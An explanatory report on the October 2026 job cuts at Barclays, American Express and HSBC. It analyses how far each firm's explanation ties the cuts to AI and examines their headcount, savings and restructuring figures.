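# AI-linked job cuts at HSBC, Barclays and American Express in October 2026

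## What was reported in October 2026, and what it means to link a job cut to AI

In October 2026 Barclays and American Express said they would cut thousands of jobs, and executives at both firms connected the cuts with artificial intelligence (AI). Earlier that month the *Financial Times* had reported that HSBC was planning deep cuts in its UK wealth management business, also as part of a push to use AI. All three are AI-linked job cuts, meaning cuts that the employer, or a report about them, connects with AI in any way, whether or not AI is the cause. The definition leaves the cause open because the explanations vary widely. Barclays' finance director credited AI with making staff more productive, while her counterpart at American Express wanted to simplify the organisation before automating it.

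Barclays is a British bank with five divisions: a UK retail bank, a UK corporate bank, a private bank and wealth manager, an investment bank and a US consumer bank (Barclays, *Q324 Results managment speech*, 2024). American Express is a credit card company that targets affluent customers with high credit scores (KSL, *AmEx lifts 2026 profit forecast, plans to cut 5% of workforce*, 2026). HSBC is Europe's biggest lender, according to Norman's *HSBC set to axe UK wealth jobs as AI takes hold* (2026). The London-based bank has a Hong Kong business, a UK business, a corporate and institutional bank and an international wealth arm (Morningstar, *HSBC Profit Growth Misses, Plans $1 Billion Buyback*, 2026).

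The main events fell within three weeks:

- 7 October: The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that HSBC meant to cut about half of the management and specialist roles in its UK wealth business and up to around 70 per cent of the financial advisers. Reuters summarised the report the same day in The Business Times' *HSBC plans job cuts across UK wealth business in AI push* (2026).
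- 22 October: Barclays published its third-quarter results and disclosed that it was cutting about 5,000 jobs, or 5 per cent of its workforce, during 2026. About 1,000 had already gone, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026).
- 23 October: Stephen Squeri, the chief executive of American Express, told analysts on the company's earnings call that it would eliminate about 5 per cent of its positions worldwide, as reported by Rogers (2026), in *American Express to make job cuts as AI revolution ramps up*. A spokesperson estimated the number at about 3,500, according to EconoTimes' *American Express Spokesperson Estimates About 3,500 Job Cuts* (2026).
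- 27 October: HSBC published its own third-quarter results. Revenue came in below estimates, partly because of slower growth in wealth, according to KSL's *HSBC's third-quarter revenue misses estimates, shares slide*. Pam Kaur, the finance chief, put $1.9 billion of cost savings down to reorganisation, fewer overlapping roles and simpler products, in remarks that appear in Chinese in Now財經's *【削減成本】滙控CFO郭珮瑛：即將完成20億美元削成本計劃*.

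The October coverage also repeated an older, larger figure for HSBC. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the bank was considering whether to cut about 20,000 jobs, though Reuters noted that HSBC had not yet decided. Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) still described the matter as unsettled on 22 October. The 20,000 figure is separate from the wealth plan, and adding the two together would be a mistake.

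### Counting jobs and costs

News stories use "job cut", "layoff" and "redundancy" almost interchangeably, but the terms can mean different things. A job cut removes a position. A redundancy, in British usage, is the dismissal of a person because the employer no longer needs their position. Employers can cut unfilled vacancies without dismissing anyone. They can also shrink their workforce through attrition, by not replacing people who resign or retire.

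Suppose a bank deletes 100 positions. If 50 were already vacant and 30 fell vacant over the year as people left, only 20 people are made redundant. The headlines "Bank cuts 100 jobs" and "Bank makes 20 redundant" would both be correct.

In the UK, employers planning large-scale redundancies must first hold talks with staff representatives, known as collective consultation. The Barclays cuts were still subject to consultation when the bank announced them, according to Human Resources Director, so the number of dismissals was not yet fixed. In July 2026, Squeri said that American Express was adding fewer customer service representatives, according to *How AI is changing work at Amex* (Adams, 2026). Slower hiring like this is neither a redundancy nor a job cut, so counts of announced cuts exclude it, although it may matter just as much to someone looking for that kind of work.

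Firms often count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one full-time worker, or two people who each work half the week. A team of six full-time and four half-time staff has ten members but eight FTE. If the four half-time staff leave, headcount falls by four and FTE by two. EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) describes the Barclays figure as a reduction in the "full-time workforce", but that wording alone doesn't make clear how part-time staff are counted.

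Two more terms describe where in a bank the cuts fall. Support functions are the departments that serve the rest of the firm, such as technology, operations, finance and human resources. The middle and back office are the staff who check, process and record the bank's business without dealing with clients. The categories overlap. Someone who settles trades, for example, works in operations, which is a support function, and is also part of the back office. Barclays expects most of its cuts to come in support functions, including among software developers. The financial advisers in the HSBC report, by contrast, deal with clients.

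Gross savings are the costs a firm removes, before subtracting new spending, inflation and the cost of making the cuts. Suppose a bank removes £100 million of annual costs, then spends £40 million more a year on technology and £30 million more on pay rises. Its gross savings are £100 million, but its yearly costs have fallen by only £30 million, and severance payments may cancel out even that reduction in the first year. Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027, according to EconoTimes. The bank was already using this measure in October 2024, when it reported £0.7 billion of such savings for the year to date, against a full-year target of about £1 billion. A gross figure leaves out the cost of making cuts, such as American Express's $336 million restructuring charge.

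### Four ways to link a cut to AI

"We are cutting jobs because of AI" can mean at least four things. The invented bank will do for all of them.

The simplest link between AI and a job cut is replacement, where AI now does the work that the departing employee did. For example, a bank might employ 40 clerks to compare payslips with mortgage applications. It installs an AI system that makes the comparison and refers unusual cases to a loan officer, and the 40 clerks leave. This is probably what most people picture when they read that AI has taken somebody's job.

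A productivity gain leads to job cuts less directly. People still do the work, but staff using AI produce more, so the employer needs fewer of them for the same output. If a coding assistant lets each of the bank's 100 developers write 25 per cent more software, then 80 developers can write as much as 100 did before (100 ÷ 1.25 = 80), and the bank can cut 20 jobs. It could also keep all 100 developers and get 25 per cent more software. Adams reports that American Express was working down a backlog of technology projects in July, which is one way a firm can use extra capacity without dismissing anyone. A productivity gain makes a cut possible, and managers then decide whether to make it. Anna Cross, the finance director of Barclays, gave this kind of explanation in a speech that Human Resources Director quotes, referring to "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive".

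With funding, the employer cuts jobs to free money for investment, including investment in AI. AI need not do any of the work that was cut. The invented bank closes 50 marketing posts and spends the salaries on computing power. It runs fewer advertisements, and AI writes none of the missing ones. The same 50 people would have left if the bank had wanted the money for new branches. According to Human Resources Director, one slide in Barclays' results presentation was titled "Structurally reducing the cost base to generate capacity for investment". That title describes funding, though it does not specify that the investment is in AI.

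The last is anticipation, where the employer cuts jobs now because it expects AI to do the work later. The bank removes 30 call-centre managers this year because it expects to have software by 2028 that will assign calls and draw up rotas. The software does not exist when they leave, and the remaining managers take on larger teams.

American Express comes closest to this, though the fit is loose. Its finance chief, Christophe Le Caillec, told CNBC that "you don't want to automate processes that are not optimally structured", and that the company would reduce layers of management so that it could automate "in the coming quarters and the coming years", as quoted in Daily Voice's *American Express To Slash 3,500 Jobs In Sweeping Restructuring* (2026). He argued that a simpler organisation is easier to automate, which would be a reason to restructure before AI arrives even if AI never did a manager's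 job. He did not claim in those remarks that AI would take over the managers' work. *Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that Squeri expected the restructuring to give the company more capacity to invest, so the explanation is also partly about funding.

Mixtures like that are normal. If the invented bank made all its cuts at once, it could announce 140 job losses "as we embrace AI", and every part of the announcement would have some basis. But AI would be doing the work of only 40 of those people. The bank would have cut another 20 jobs because colleagues had become faster, 50 to pay for investment, and 30 because of a forecast.

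An outsider trying to tell the four explanations apart would start with dates. If the jobs were cut before the AI system came into use, only funding and anticipation remain possible. The next thing to check is records of the work itself. If AI has replaced clerks, the number of applications processed without a clerk should rise as the clerks leave. If AI has made developers more productive, output per remaining developer should rise while total output stays about level. If the work has moved to a contractor or to an office in a cheaper country, neither replacement nor productivity gains explain the cut, whatever software the bank bought in the meantime. Testing the funding explanation means checking the budget to see where the saved salaries went, and whether the jobs had anything to do with AI. Anticipation is hard to test at the time of the cut. Someone has to check a few years later whether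 the system arrived, whether it does the work, and whether the firm has hired people back.

Even good records of this sort leave open the harder question of what the firm would have done without AI. A bank that has cut costs every year for a decade would probably have cut some jobs this year too. The best evidence is a comparison, such as between two similar teams of which only one received the AI tool. Companies seldom offer such a comparison on an earnings call.

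### AI washing

Critics suspect that employers exploit this vagueness by blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes, a practice known as AI washing. Human Resources Director, citing the *New York Times*, notes that investors are looking for evidence that AI can raise profits. An executive who presents a cut as the result of new technology therefore sounds better than one who presents it as a way to save money. Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, accused Barclays of using AI "as an excuse" to discard its workforce.

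An accusation of "AI washing" can be partly right. Suppose the invented bank also closes some branches because customers have stopped visiting them, cutting 60 branch staff, and calls all 200 of its job cuts "AI-driven". That description is false for the branch staff and true for the 40 clerks. For the other 100, it depends on which of the weaker links to AI one counts. The bank has exaggerated, but a single verdict of "AI washing" or "not AI washing" on all 200 cuts would hide the differences between these groups.

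The Barclays cuts show that job losses can be linked to AI to different degrees. *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, attributed the cuts to technology investment "over a number of years" and called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Ordinary software, simpler processes and a three-year cost programme that was already near its end could account for many of the cuts, while Cross's remark about developers could still be accurate for some of them. Two outside analysts gave similar accounts. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell told the BBC that banks had not yet made big moves towards widespread AI, and Will Howlett of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot said that years of heavy technology spending were starting to result in smaller headcounts. Neither had inside knowledge of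 which roles Barclays was removing, so these are only informed opinions.

### Announced cuts and reported plans

The October stories also differ in how firmly anyone stands behind them. At Barclays and American Express, named executives gave investors the figures on the record, and a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. Later accounts will show roughly how far staff numbers fell, although hiring elsewhere in the firm can obscure the cuts. No auditor checks whether AI was the reason for a cut.

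HSBC's wealth cuts were reported as a plan, with percentages from unnamed people familiar with it. In its statement to the *Financial Times*, the bank referred to "more digitally enabled products and journeys" but confirmed no numbers. Unnamed sources are often right, and HSBC was reportedly already consulting on the changes, which suggests the plan was serious. But a firm can revise a plan during consultation, and a source may have seen only one version of it. The Business Times and Norman both give the 70 per cent figure for advisers, but both took it from the same *Financial Times* report, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

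These differences determine the order of the evidence below. Company disclosures from Barclays and American Express come first, since they establish what the firms committed to and how their executives explained it. The HSBC report follows, because comparing it with two on-the-record announcements makes it easier to judge how much is missing from it. Official notices and layoff tallies come next. They are kept outside the firm, but the reasons they record usually come from the employer, so they are better evidence of how often employers cite AI than of how often AI is the cause. Other banks' cuts and industry surveys then help show whether the explanations are typical. Experiments and payroll studies come last because they depend least on what employers choose to say. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up a kind of work, or whether employment in it has fallen, but most of the workers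 they study are not the ones whom Barclays, American Express or HSBC are letting go.

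## Barclays: what the bank disclosed with its results

Barclays explained its job cuts on 22 October 2026 in a slide presentation, a speech to analysts and a call with reporters. The wording varied slightly, so news reports disagree on some details. They agree that the bank is removing about 5,000 jobs during 2026 from a workforce of about 93,000 at the end of 2025, the figure given by 杨 (2026) in *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*. That is 5.4 per cent, which Barclays rounded to 5 per cent.

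Barclays cut about 1,000 of the jobs in the first half of the year. The other 4,000 fall in the third and fourth quarters, according to Norman, and Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) also gives the end of 2026 as the deadline. The schedule is tight for cuts still subject to consultation in late October, and some people may leave in 2027 even if the bank decides which posts to close before then. If Barclays hired nobody to offset the cuts, it would finish with about 88,000 staff.

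### Where the jobs are

Human Resources Director, citing the BBC, reports that the cuts centre on the UK retail bank but that a significant share will fall in India. Barclays does some of the back-office work for its UK operations there, so an employee in India who checks British account applications, for example, would belong to the UK business. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI is coming for bankers* that the bank described the cuts as worldwide and expected them to affect its UK arm most. Venkatakrishnan said that they ran "across the bank" and were "primarily related to operational and functional roles that service our business".

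Barclays is cutting posts in India as well as Britain, so offshoring to India cannot account for all of the 5,000 cuts. Banks have long saved money by moving back-office work to countries with lower wages, but a bank that did only this would add posts in India. Offshoring could still account for some of the cuts, since a bank can close one team in India while moving other work there.

*Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Cross also gave figures for customer-facing staff in the results speech. Cross said better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10 per cent over the past year, and better technology inside the call centres had made staff there more productive. These effects compound, so if calls fall by 10 per cent and each agent handles 5 per cent more calls (an invented figure, as Cross gave none), the bank needs about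 14 per cent fewer agents for the same service (0.90 ÷ 1.05 = 0.857). Cross said changes to branch staffing had also reduced employees per branch by about 10 per cent. Barclays did not say how many jobs any of these percentages represented.

### What the 60 per cent refers to

Nearly every account of the announcement reports that about 60 per cent of the cuts concern support functions, but the accounts differ on which cuts the figure covers. In her speech, Cross applied it to "the actions". Business Standard, which carried a Reuters story, applies it to the overall job cuts, citing what Cross told reporters. *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, also applies it to the overall cuts. According to Human Resources Director, however, Barclays applied it in its presentation only to the cuts in the second half of the year.

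The presentation is the best source on this because it is the bank's own document and has the most specific wording. Cross's word "actions" also fits it, because Barclays uses "structural cost actions" for one-off spending, such as severance pay, that lowers later costs. Reuters paraphrased her remark to reporters and may have dropped a qualification. The 60 per cent therefore most likely refers to the roughly 4,000 second-half cuts, or about 2,400 jobs in support functions.

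Support functions account for between 48 and 68 per cent of the year's 5,000 job cuts, depending on how many of the 1,000 earlier cuts were in those functions. The total is 2,400 if none of them were and 3,400 if all of them were. If the earlier cuts had the same mix as the later ones, the total is 3,000 and the Reuters version is also right.

Software developers are only one group within the support functions, so reading the 60 per cent as a count of developers would be a more serious mistake. Cross described the support-function cuts as "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Cameron makes a much stronger claim, writing that support functions were the bank's term for "fewer developers". Developers could be a large or small part of the 2,400, and none of the reports of Cross's remarks gives a number.

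### What Cross and Venkatakrishnan said about AI

Barclays' most direct link between AI and job cuts was Cross's remark about developers, which describes a productivity gain. Venkatakrishnan gave AI a smaller part. He said "We will employ AI at scale," but compared AI to the icing on a cake. In Mawson's account of his speech, the cake is a wider overhaul of the bank's technology, with standardised data, modern infrastructure and simpler processes. Venkatakrishnan also said that the bank had to build the infrastructure before it could benefit from AI, and that not all of the cuts were due to AI, according to the BBC's report of his remarks in Human Resources Director.

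How consistent the two statements are depends on how many developers are leaving. If 500 of the 5,000 jobs belonged to developers and AI was the reason for all 500 cuts, Cross would be right about the developers, and Venkatakrishnan could fairly call AI "icing" because it explained only a tenth of the total. If 2,000 of the jobs belonged to developers, "icing" would be a strange word. His remark is therefore some reason to think that the AI-related share is small, provided he chose the metaphor with the numbers in mind, which he may not have done.

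Several of the bank's other explanations have no clear connection with AI at all:

| What the bank described | Kind of link to AI |
|---|---|
| Fewer developers, as AI makes staff more productive (Cross) | Productivity gain |
| Fewer calls, because customers have better technology (Cross) | Replacement, but only if the technology is AI and not an ordinary app or website |
| More productive call-centre staff, through better technology (Cross) | Productivity gain, with the same proviso |
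| Fewer employees per branch, through changes to staffing (Cross) | None stated |
| Operational and functional roles cut after years of technology investment (Venkatakrishnan) | Mainly older technology, with AI as an addition |
| A lower cost base, to create capacity for investment (presentation) | Funding, with no statement that the investment is in AI |

The table does not include anticipation, meaning cutting jobs now because AI is expected to do the work later. Venkatakrishnan tied the cuts to investments the bank had already made. He did speak of AI in the future tense, which could suggest anticipation, but he was explaining the order in which the bank had to build things.

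Barclays gave no figure for the jobs it was cutting because of AI, at least in any of the reports of its results. An honest figure would be hard to produce. If a bank moves its records from several old systems to one new one and also gives its developers a coding assistant, both changes reduce the work of maintaining software. A manager who then cuts ten jobs has no obvious way to divide them between the two changes. But Barclays could have published the number of developers it was cutting, or some measure of how much software its developers each produced before and after they began using AI tools. Without either, outsiders cannot check Cross's statement.

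Some indirect evidence suggests that the bank was already using AI. Microsoft had announced that it would roll out its Copilot assistant to 100,000 Barclays employees, and Craig Bright, the bank's chief information officer, described the roll-out as a way of "making it easier to get things done". Microsoft sells the product, though, and an announcement that staff will receive a tool is weak evidence of how much faster they work with it. This version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a general office assistant and not mainly a tool for programmers, so it fits Cross's broad phrase about "our people" better than her example of developers.

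Other AI systems at Barclays were still on trial. The bank is one of eight firms in the second round of a programme in which the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, helps firms to test AI applications. *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (Ingham, 2026) reports that testing began in April and should finish by the end of the year. Applications still on trial in October are unlikely to have replaced many people by then. This reasoning does not apply to tools the bank had already put into general use, which may well include coding assistants.

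Ingham also recalls an April interview in which Vim Maru, the head of Barclays UK, compared AI with cash machines. Maru said banks had redeployed staff after introducing the machines instead of making them redundant. Six months later, Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts, centred on its UK retail business. Maru's comparison gave staff little warning of this, though he had been cautious about what AI would mean for the workforce and does not seem to have promised anything. Barclays may yet redeploy some of the people whose posts it closes.

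### The cost programme

Barclays had reasons to cut costs regardless of AI. In February 2026 it set targets for 2028, listed in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Barclays reports double-digit returns across all divisions in 2025*. The bank wanted income to grow by more than 5 per cent a year from 2025 and its cost-to-income ratio (costs as a percentage of income) to fall to the low 50s.

Together, these two targets leave little room for costs to rise. Barclays spent £17.7 billion in 2025, or 61 per cent of its income, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the fourth quarter of that year, which puts its income at about £29 billion (17.7 ÷ 0.61). Three years of growth at 5 per cent, the bank's minimum target, would raise that to about £33.6 billion. If "low 50s" means 52 per cent, the bank could spend about £17.5 billion in 2028 (33.6 × 0.52), slightly less than in 2025. It would have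 to absorb three years of pay rises, inflation and new investment without increasing its total costs. Faster income growth would allow more spending, but at the minimum rate the bank needs large savings every year, whether or not they come from AI.

Barclays made £700 million of gross savings in 2025, but other spending more than offset them, and its total costs rose by £1 billion. Nearly half of that increase came from including Tesco Bank, which it had acquired. Without the savings, costs would have risen by about £1.7 billion.

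The October cuts fall within two savings programmes. The older one had a target of £2 billion for 2024 to 2026, and the bank had reached £1.7 billion of it by the end of 2025. The newer one has a target of about £2 billion for 2026 to 2028, or "over £2bn" in Norman's account. The £1.1 billion that Barclays expects to save in 2027 would be more than half of the newer target, but it is close to the roughly £1 billion the bank saved in 2024 (the £1.7 billion less the £700 million saved in 2025). The size of the 2027 figure is therefore not evidence of a powerful new source of savings such as AI.

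Barclays has cut this many jobs before, removing about 5,000 posts in 2023, according to City AM's *Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 in bid to ‘simplify and reshape’*. Most were in the UK bank's operating office and in Barclays Execution Services, the unit that housed many of the bank's support functions. A spokesperson attributed the cuts to fewer layers of management and better "technology and automation capabilities". The published statement did not mention AI. Part of the reduction came from leaving vacancies unfilled during a hiring freeze.

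The earlier cuts closely resemble those of 2026 in size, kinds of role and reasons, except that AI is now one of the reasons. They are probably the best available guide to what Barclays would have done without AI, and they suggest that the bank would have cut many support jobs anyway. But they come from only one earlier year. A bank that has already cut 5,000 posts may find it harder to cut another 5,000, and AI might have made the second round possible.

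Barclays now expects to spend about £600 million on restructuring in 2026, roughly twice its earlier estimate, according to media reports that 财联社 cites. It booked £201 million of restructuring costs in the third quarter alone, compared with close to £300 million in all of 2025. One possible reason for the increase is that AI tools improved and managers found they could do without more people. Another is that shareholders were losing patience. 财联社 notes that investors had been unhappy with the costs in the bank's half-year results, even though Barclays had announced a new round of savings in February. Cross told analysts that the second-half restructuring was substantial and reflected both a simpler organisation and the effects of AI. The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) reports the same two reasons, but neither account gives a breakdown of how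 many cuts are due to each.

RTÉ's *Barclays lifts profit, raises targets as looks to AI to trim costs* reports that Barclays was already talking about using technology such as AI to cut costs when it published its targets in February. So the bank did not first bring up AI in October to explain an embarrassing number. But in February it presented AI as a way to meet a cost target, and managers who have told investors that AI will save money have a reason to conclude that it has.

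The third-quarter results give little evidence of why Barclays cut the jobs. Pre-tax profit rose by 12 per cent to £2.3 billion, so the bank could have kept these people and remained very profitable. But profit fell short of the £2.4 billion that analysts expected, mainly because income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities dropped by 19 per cent. Costs were 62 per cent of income, down from 63 per cent a year earlier but still far above the low 50s. A profitable bank under pressure to become more profitable might cut jobs for any of the reasons Barclays gave.

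Barclays' profit is relevant to the funding explanation in the bank's slide. The cuts use up money in 2026, because the restructuring costs come first and most of the savings arrive in 2027. Barclays can then spend the savings on technology or on staff elsewhere, or return them to shareholders. It announced a further £500 million share buyback on the same day as the cuts, and it plans to return more than £15 billion to shareholders between 2026 and 2028. No one can trace the savings from a particular salary to a particular use, but investment is clearly only one possible use of the money.

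### The saving per job

Dividing the £1.1 billion of expected savings by 5,000 jobs gives £220,000 a job. That is almost certainly more than these posts in operations, software and call centres cost per year.

Barclays' total costs in its 2025 accounts were £17.7 billion, or about £190,000 for each of its 93,000 staff. That total includes buildings, computers, advertising and everything else the bank pays for, so the average employee must cost well under £190,000. The £220,000 figure exceeds even this upper limit.

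A more realistic figure comes from Barclays Execution Services. In 2023 RTTNews reported that the unit had annual staff costs of £2 billion and about 22,300 employees at the end of 2022, or roughly £90,000 per employee. Pay has risen since, and £110,000 would allow for an increase of about 22 per cent. The table shows how much of the £1.1 billion the job cuts could provide at each of these costs.

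| Assumed yearly cost of a job | Saving from 5,000 jobs | Share of £1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| £90,000 (support unit, 2022) | £450 million | 41% |
| £110,000 (the same, with pay rises) | £550 million | 50% |
| £190,000 (all the bank's costs per employee, 2025) | £950 million | 86% |

About half is a reasonable estimate, though it may be too high, because a significant share of the cuts will fall in India, where jobs usually cost less than the same jobs in Britain. But some of the departing staff may be senior people who cost far more than the average for their unit.

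The rest of the £1.1 billion must come from savings other than these 5,000 salaries. Banks can save on office space, suppliers and old computer systems that they switch off, and some of the 2027 savings may stem from measures that Barclays took before this year. Reports of the results do not break the figure down, and they disagree on what it measures. Mawson ties it to the restructuring programme that includes the job cuts, while Human Resources Director attributes it to the bank's efficiency measures in general, which fits the size of the figure better.

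Some of the other half may also come from AI. Barclays might, for example, need fewer outside contractors because AI has made its own developers faster. That would save money without cutting jobs at the bank, since contractors are not on its payroll. But the sum does show that the £1.1 billion can't be treated as the value of the work that AI has taken over from 5,000 people.

### Unite's charge and the outside views

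The trade union Unite rejected the bank's explanation on the day of the announcement. Graham accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse and of taking a "short-term, kneejerk approach". She said Unite recognised the need for new technology, but that employers should train people so they could stay in work as it arrived. By 23 October the union was in what it called urgent and frank talks with the bank, according to 财联社, and Graham wanted to "reset this destructive announcement".

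Her charge that AI is an excuse fits some of what Barclays said better than the rest. Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive, said openly that AI was not the main reason for the 5,000 cuts, which makes it hard to accuse the bank of hiding behind AI, though critics have since used his remark about icing against it. If the bank had blamed AI for all the cuts, the history of its cost programme would be strong evidence against that explanation. The accusation has more force against Cross's claim about developers, which the bank did not support with figures, and against headlines that presented the whole programme as a result of AI. Barclays did not write those headlines, but it probably expected them.

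In its reply, Barclays said more about training than about AI. A spokesperson told *Newsweek* that the bank was "building the workforce and skills needed to deliver our strategy", and the bank pointed to a £150 million investment in its employees' future skills by 2030. That is about £1,600 for each of its 93,000 employees over the whole period, and a quarter of what Barclays reportedly expects to spend on restructuring in 2026 alone. The investment partly addresses Graham's complaint that the bank should invest in skills, but it does not show that AI caused any particular cut.

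Outside observers mostly agreed with Venkatakrishnan's account. Howlett's emphasis on years of technology spending is close to what the chief executive said. Mould, who doubted that banks had moved far on AI, also told the BBC that they would weigh security and customer service before using it to save money. That caution applies most strongly to systems that deal with customers or handle their money. A coding assistant whose work a developer checks is a smaller risk, so Mould's view of banks in general and Cross's account of her developers could both be right.

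Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, given the bank's wider programme to cut costs and modernise. But he saw the announcement as a sign that investment in AI was beginning to influence employment decisions in banking. He was struck by the kinds of job involved, because earlier discussion of AI had focused on routine and entry-level work, while Barclays had singled out software developers.

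## American Express: what the company said with its results

Unlike Barclays, which singled out software developers, American Express named no occupation. It described the jobs it was cutting mainly by their level in the hierarchy. Squeri told analysts on 23 October that the cuts came from a review he had begun earlier in the year. According to Sellers's account of the call, Squeri had asked senior executives to simplify their parts of the company, focus their teams on the most critical work and remove layers that slowed decisions.

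### Whether 3,500 jobs is 5 per cent

Squeri gave analysts only a percentage. The estimate of 3,500 jobs came from a spokesperson, who told the trade publication Banking Dive that the company had roughly 78,000 employees. EconoTimes points out that 3,500 is about 4.5 per cent of that number. It is 4.6 per cent of the 76,800 people the company employed at the end of 2025.

Five per cent of American Express's workforce would be about 3,800 jobs on the older headcount and 3,900 on the newer one. A changed headcount cannot explain the gap between these figures and 3,500, because the workforce has grown, which widens the gap. For 3,500 jobs to be exactly 5 per cent, the company would need to have 70,000 employees.

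Rounding is the most likely explanation for the difference. The spokesperson's numbers were both approximate, and 3,540 jobs out of 77,600, for example, would be 4.56 per cent, which rounds to 5. The two figures may also count different things. Squeri spoke of positions, while the spokesperson may have meant people, so 400 vacant posts among the 3,900 positions could also explain the difference. The company has said nothing that favours this explanation over rounding, and a difference of 300 or 400 jobs matters little for the rest of the account.

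### Which jobs, and where

Le Caillec, the finance chief, gave the most specific description of the cuts. He told CNBC that the company would have fewer layers of management and that the remaining managers would have wider spans of control, meaning more people would report directly to each of them.

Wider spans can remove a lot of jobs without any new technology. Almost everyone in a company reports to one manager, so the number of managers is roughly the headcount divided by the average span. Suppose, for illustration, that the average span at American Express were six, which would mean about 13,000 managers among its 78,000 staff. If all 3,500 job cuts fell on managers, 9,500 managers would be left in a workforce of 74,500. The average span would rise to 7.8, or about two more people for each remaining manager.

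If the average was ten people per manager before the cuts, the same cut would raise it above 17, which is a lot for one manager to supervise. In that case, many of the 3,500 probably would not be managers. American Express has not disclosed its average number of people per manager or how many of the departing staff are managers.

The company has not named the places affected either. According to Rogers, it had about 25,900 employees in the US and 50,900 elsewhere at the end of 2025. The Star-Telegram (2026) puts the US figure at 29,500, but that would make the total 80,400 instead of 76,800, so two digits were probably swapped. If the company spread the cuts evenly, about 2,300 of the 3,500 would fall outside the US. But a cut aimed at management could fall more heavily on the US if more of the senior managers work there. American Express also employs 1,500 people in London and has not said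 whether any of them will lose their jobs, according to Ingham (2026), in *American Express to cut 3,500 jobs as quarterly costs rise*.

The spokesperson declined to give Banking Dive further details, and the company has published no timetable. US employers must file official notices before many large layoffs, and these may give some of the dates and places. If the next annual report again divides staff between the US and other countries, it should show roughly where the workforce shrank, though new hiring could hide some of the cuts.

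American Express has not announced severance terms. Its restructuring charge of $336 million before tax, or $253 million after tax, averages $96,000 before tax for each of the 3,500 jobs. The average severance payment is probably lower, because such charges can include other costs, such as closing offices.

### How AI came into the explanation

Daily Voice, citing a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, said the restructuring was meant to reduce costs, improve efficiency and prepare for the growing use of AI. Squeri added a fourth aim, to free resources for investment. Only the third aim links the cuts directly to AI.

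| Stated reason | Kind of link to AI |
|---|---|
| Lower costs (*Wall Street Journal*, relayed by Daily Voice) | None stated |
| Greater efficiency and faster decisions (Squeri) | None stated |
| A simpler structure, which the company can then automate (Le Caillec) | Anticipation, though a loose fit |
| More capacity to invest in the company's priorities (Squeri) | Funding, with no statement that the investment is in AI |

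The table does not include replacement or productivity gains because, in the accounts of the announcement, neither executive claims that AI already does the work of the people who are leaving, or that it has made the remaining staff productive enough to manage without them. Squeri came closest when, after noting how much talk there was of companies using AI to raise productivity and automate processes, he said, "We are using AI to do all of those things too." But Rogers reports this as part of a wider discussion of AI at the company, not as Squeri's reason for cutting 5 per cent of positions.

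The link to AI therefore rests largely on Le Caillec's interview with CNBC, which outlets weighted differently. Canadian HR Reporter's headline, *Amex to cut 5 per cent of workforce 'to prepare for AI'* (2026), fairly summarizes what he said. Rogers went further and called the cuts "fueled by" the rise of AI. The Reuters story that KSL carried described the cuts as part of a restructuring and did not mention AI.

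710 WOR's *American Express To Cut 5% Of Jobs As AI Reshapes Business* (2026) states that the company wants to "invest more in artificial intelligence". In fuller accounts, Squeri speaks of investing in the business generally, and the radio station tagged its article as AI-assisted, so the claim about AI investment needs better support.

Le Caillec's argument for restructuring first is sensible. Suppose a refund needs approval from four people when two would do. If the company automates the process as it stands, it pays for software that collects two unnecessary approvals. Removing a layer of management first may remove those approvals. But the same argument would justify almost any reorganisation at a company that hopes to automate something later. It supports these particular cuts only if the company automates the processes its departing managers were part of, and Le Caillec allowed several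 years for that.

### The AI that American Express already uses

Much of the AI Squeri described is used in customer service. He said the company had launched its first conversational voice agents, AI systems that talk with customers. Staff were also getting AI tools to resolve complaints and disputes faster, he said, while people still handled cases that needed personal attention.

Other projects are meant to win business. The company is working with OpenAI to bring restaurant reservations from its Resy service into ChatGPT, according to *American Express Co Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the third-quarter call. It is also building tools for agentic payments, in which an AI agent buys something for a customer, and has a form of purchase protection for them. The company is setting rules for how outside agents reach customers' accounts and benefits, according to PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job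 Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026). Squeri said it was "early in the game" for agentic payments and that their volume was still small.

These systems have no obvious connection to removing layers of management. A voice agent that answers calls could replace a customer service representative, and a good dispute tool could let one representative do the work of two, but neither does much of a middle manager's job. The company may have other AI for scheduling, reporting or approvals, but its executives did not cite it as a reason for the cuts.

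The clearest sign that AI has affected staffing at American Express is the slower hiring of customer service representatives that Squeri described in July. Adams reported at the same time that the company's backlog of technology projects was shrinking. Both American Express and Barclays had more capacity to write software, but Barclays said it would employ fewer developers, while American Express, at least in July, was completing more projects.

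American Express published little that would let an outsider measure these effects. Accounts of the October call give no figures for the share of calls that voice agents complete, the time saved per dispute or the change in fraud losses. The Star-Telegram credits AI with making the company's operations more efficient and improving its security, also without figures, and notes that the workforce grew during the same period.

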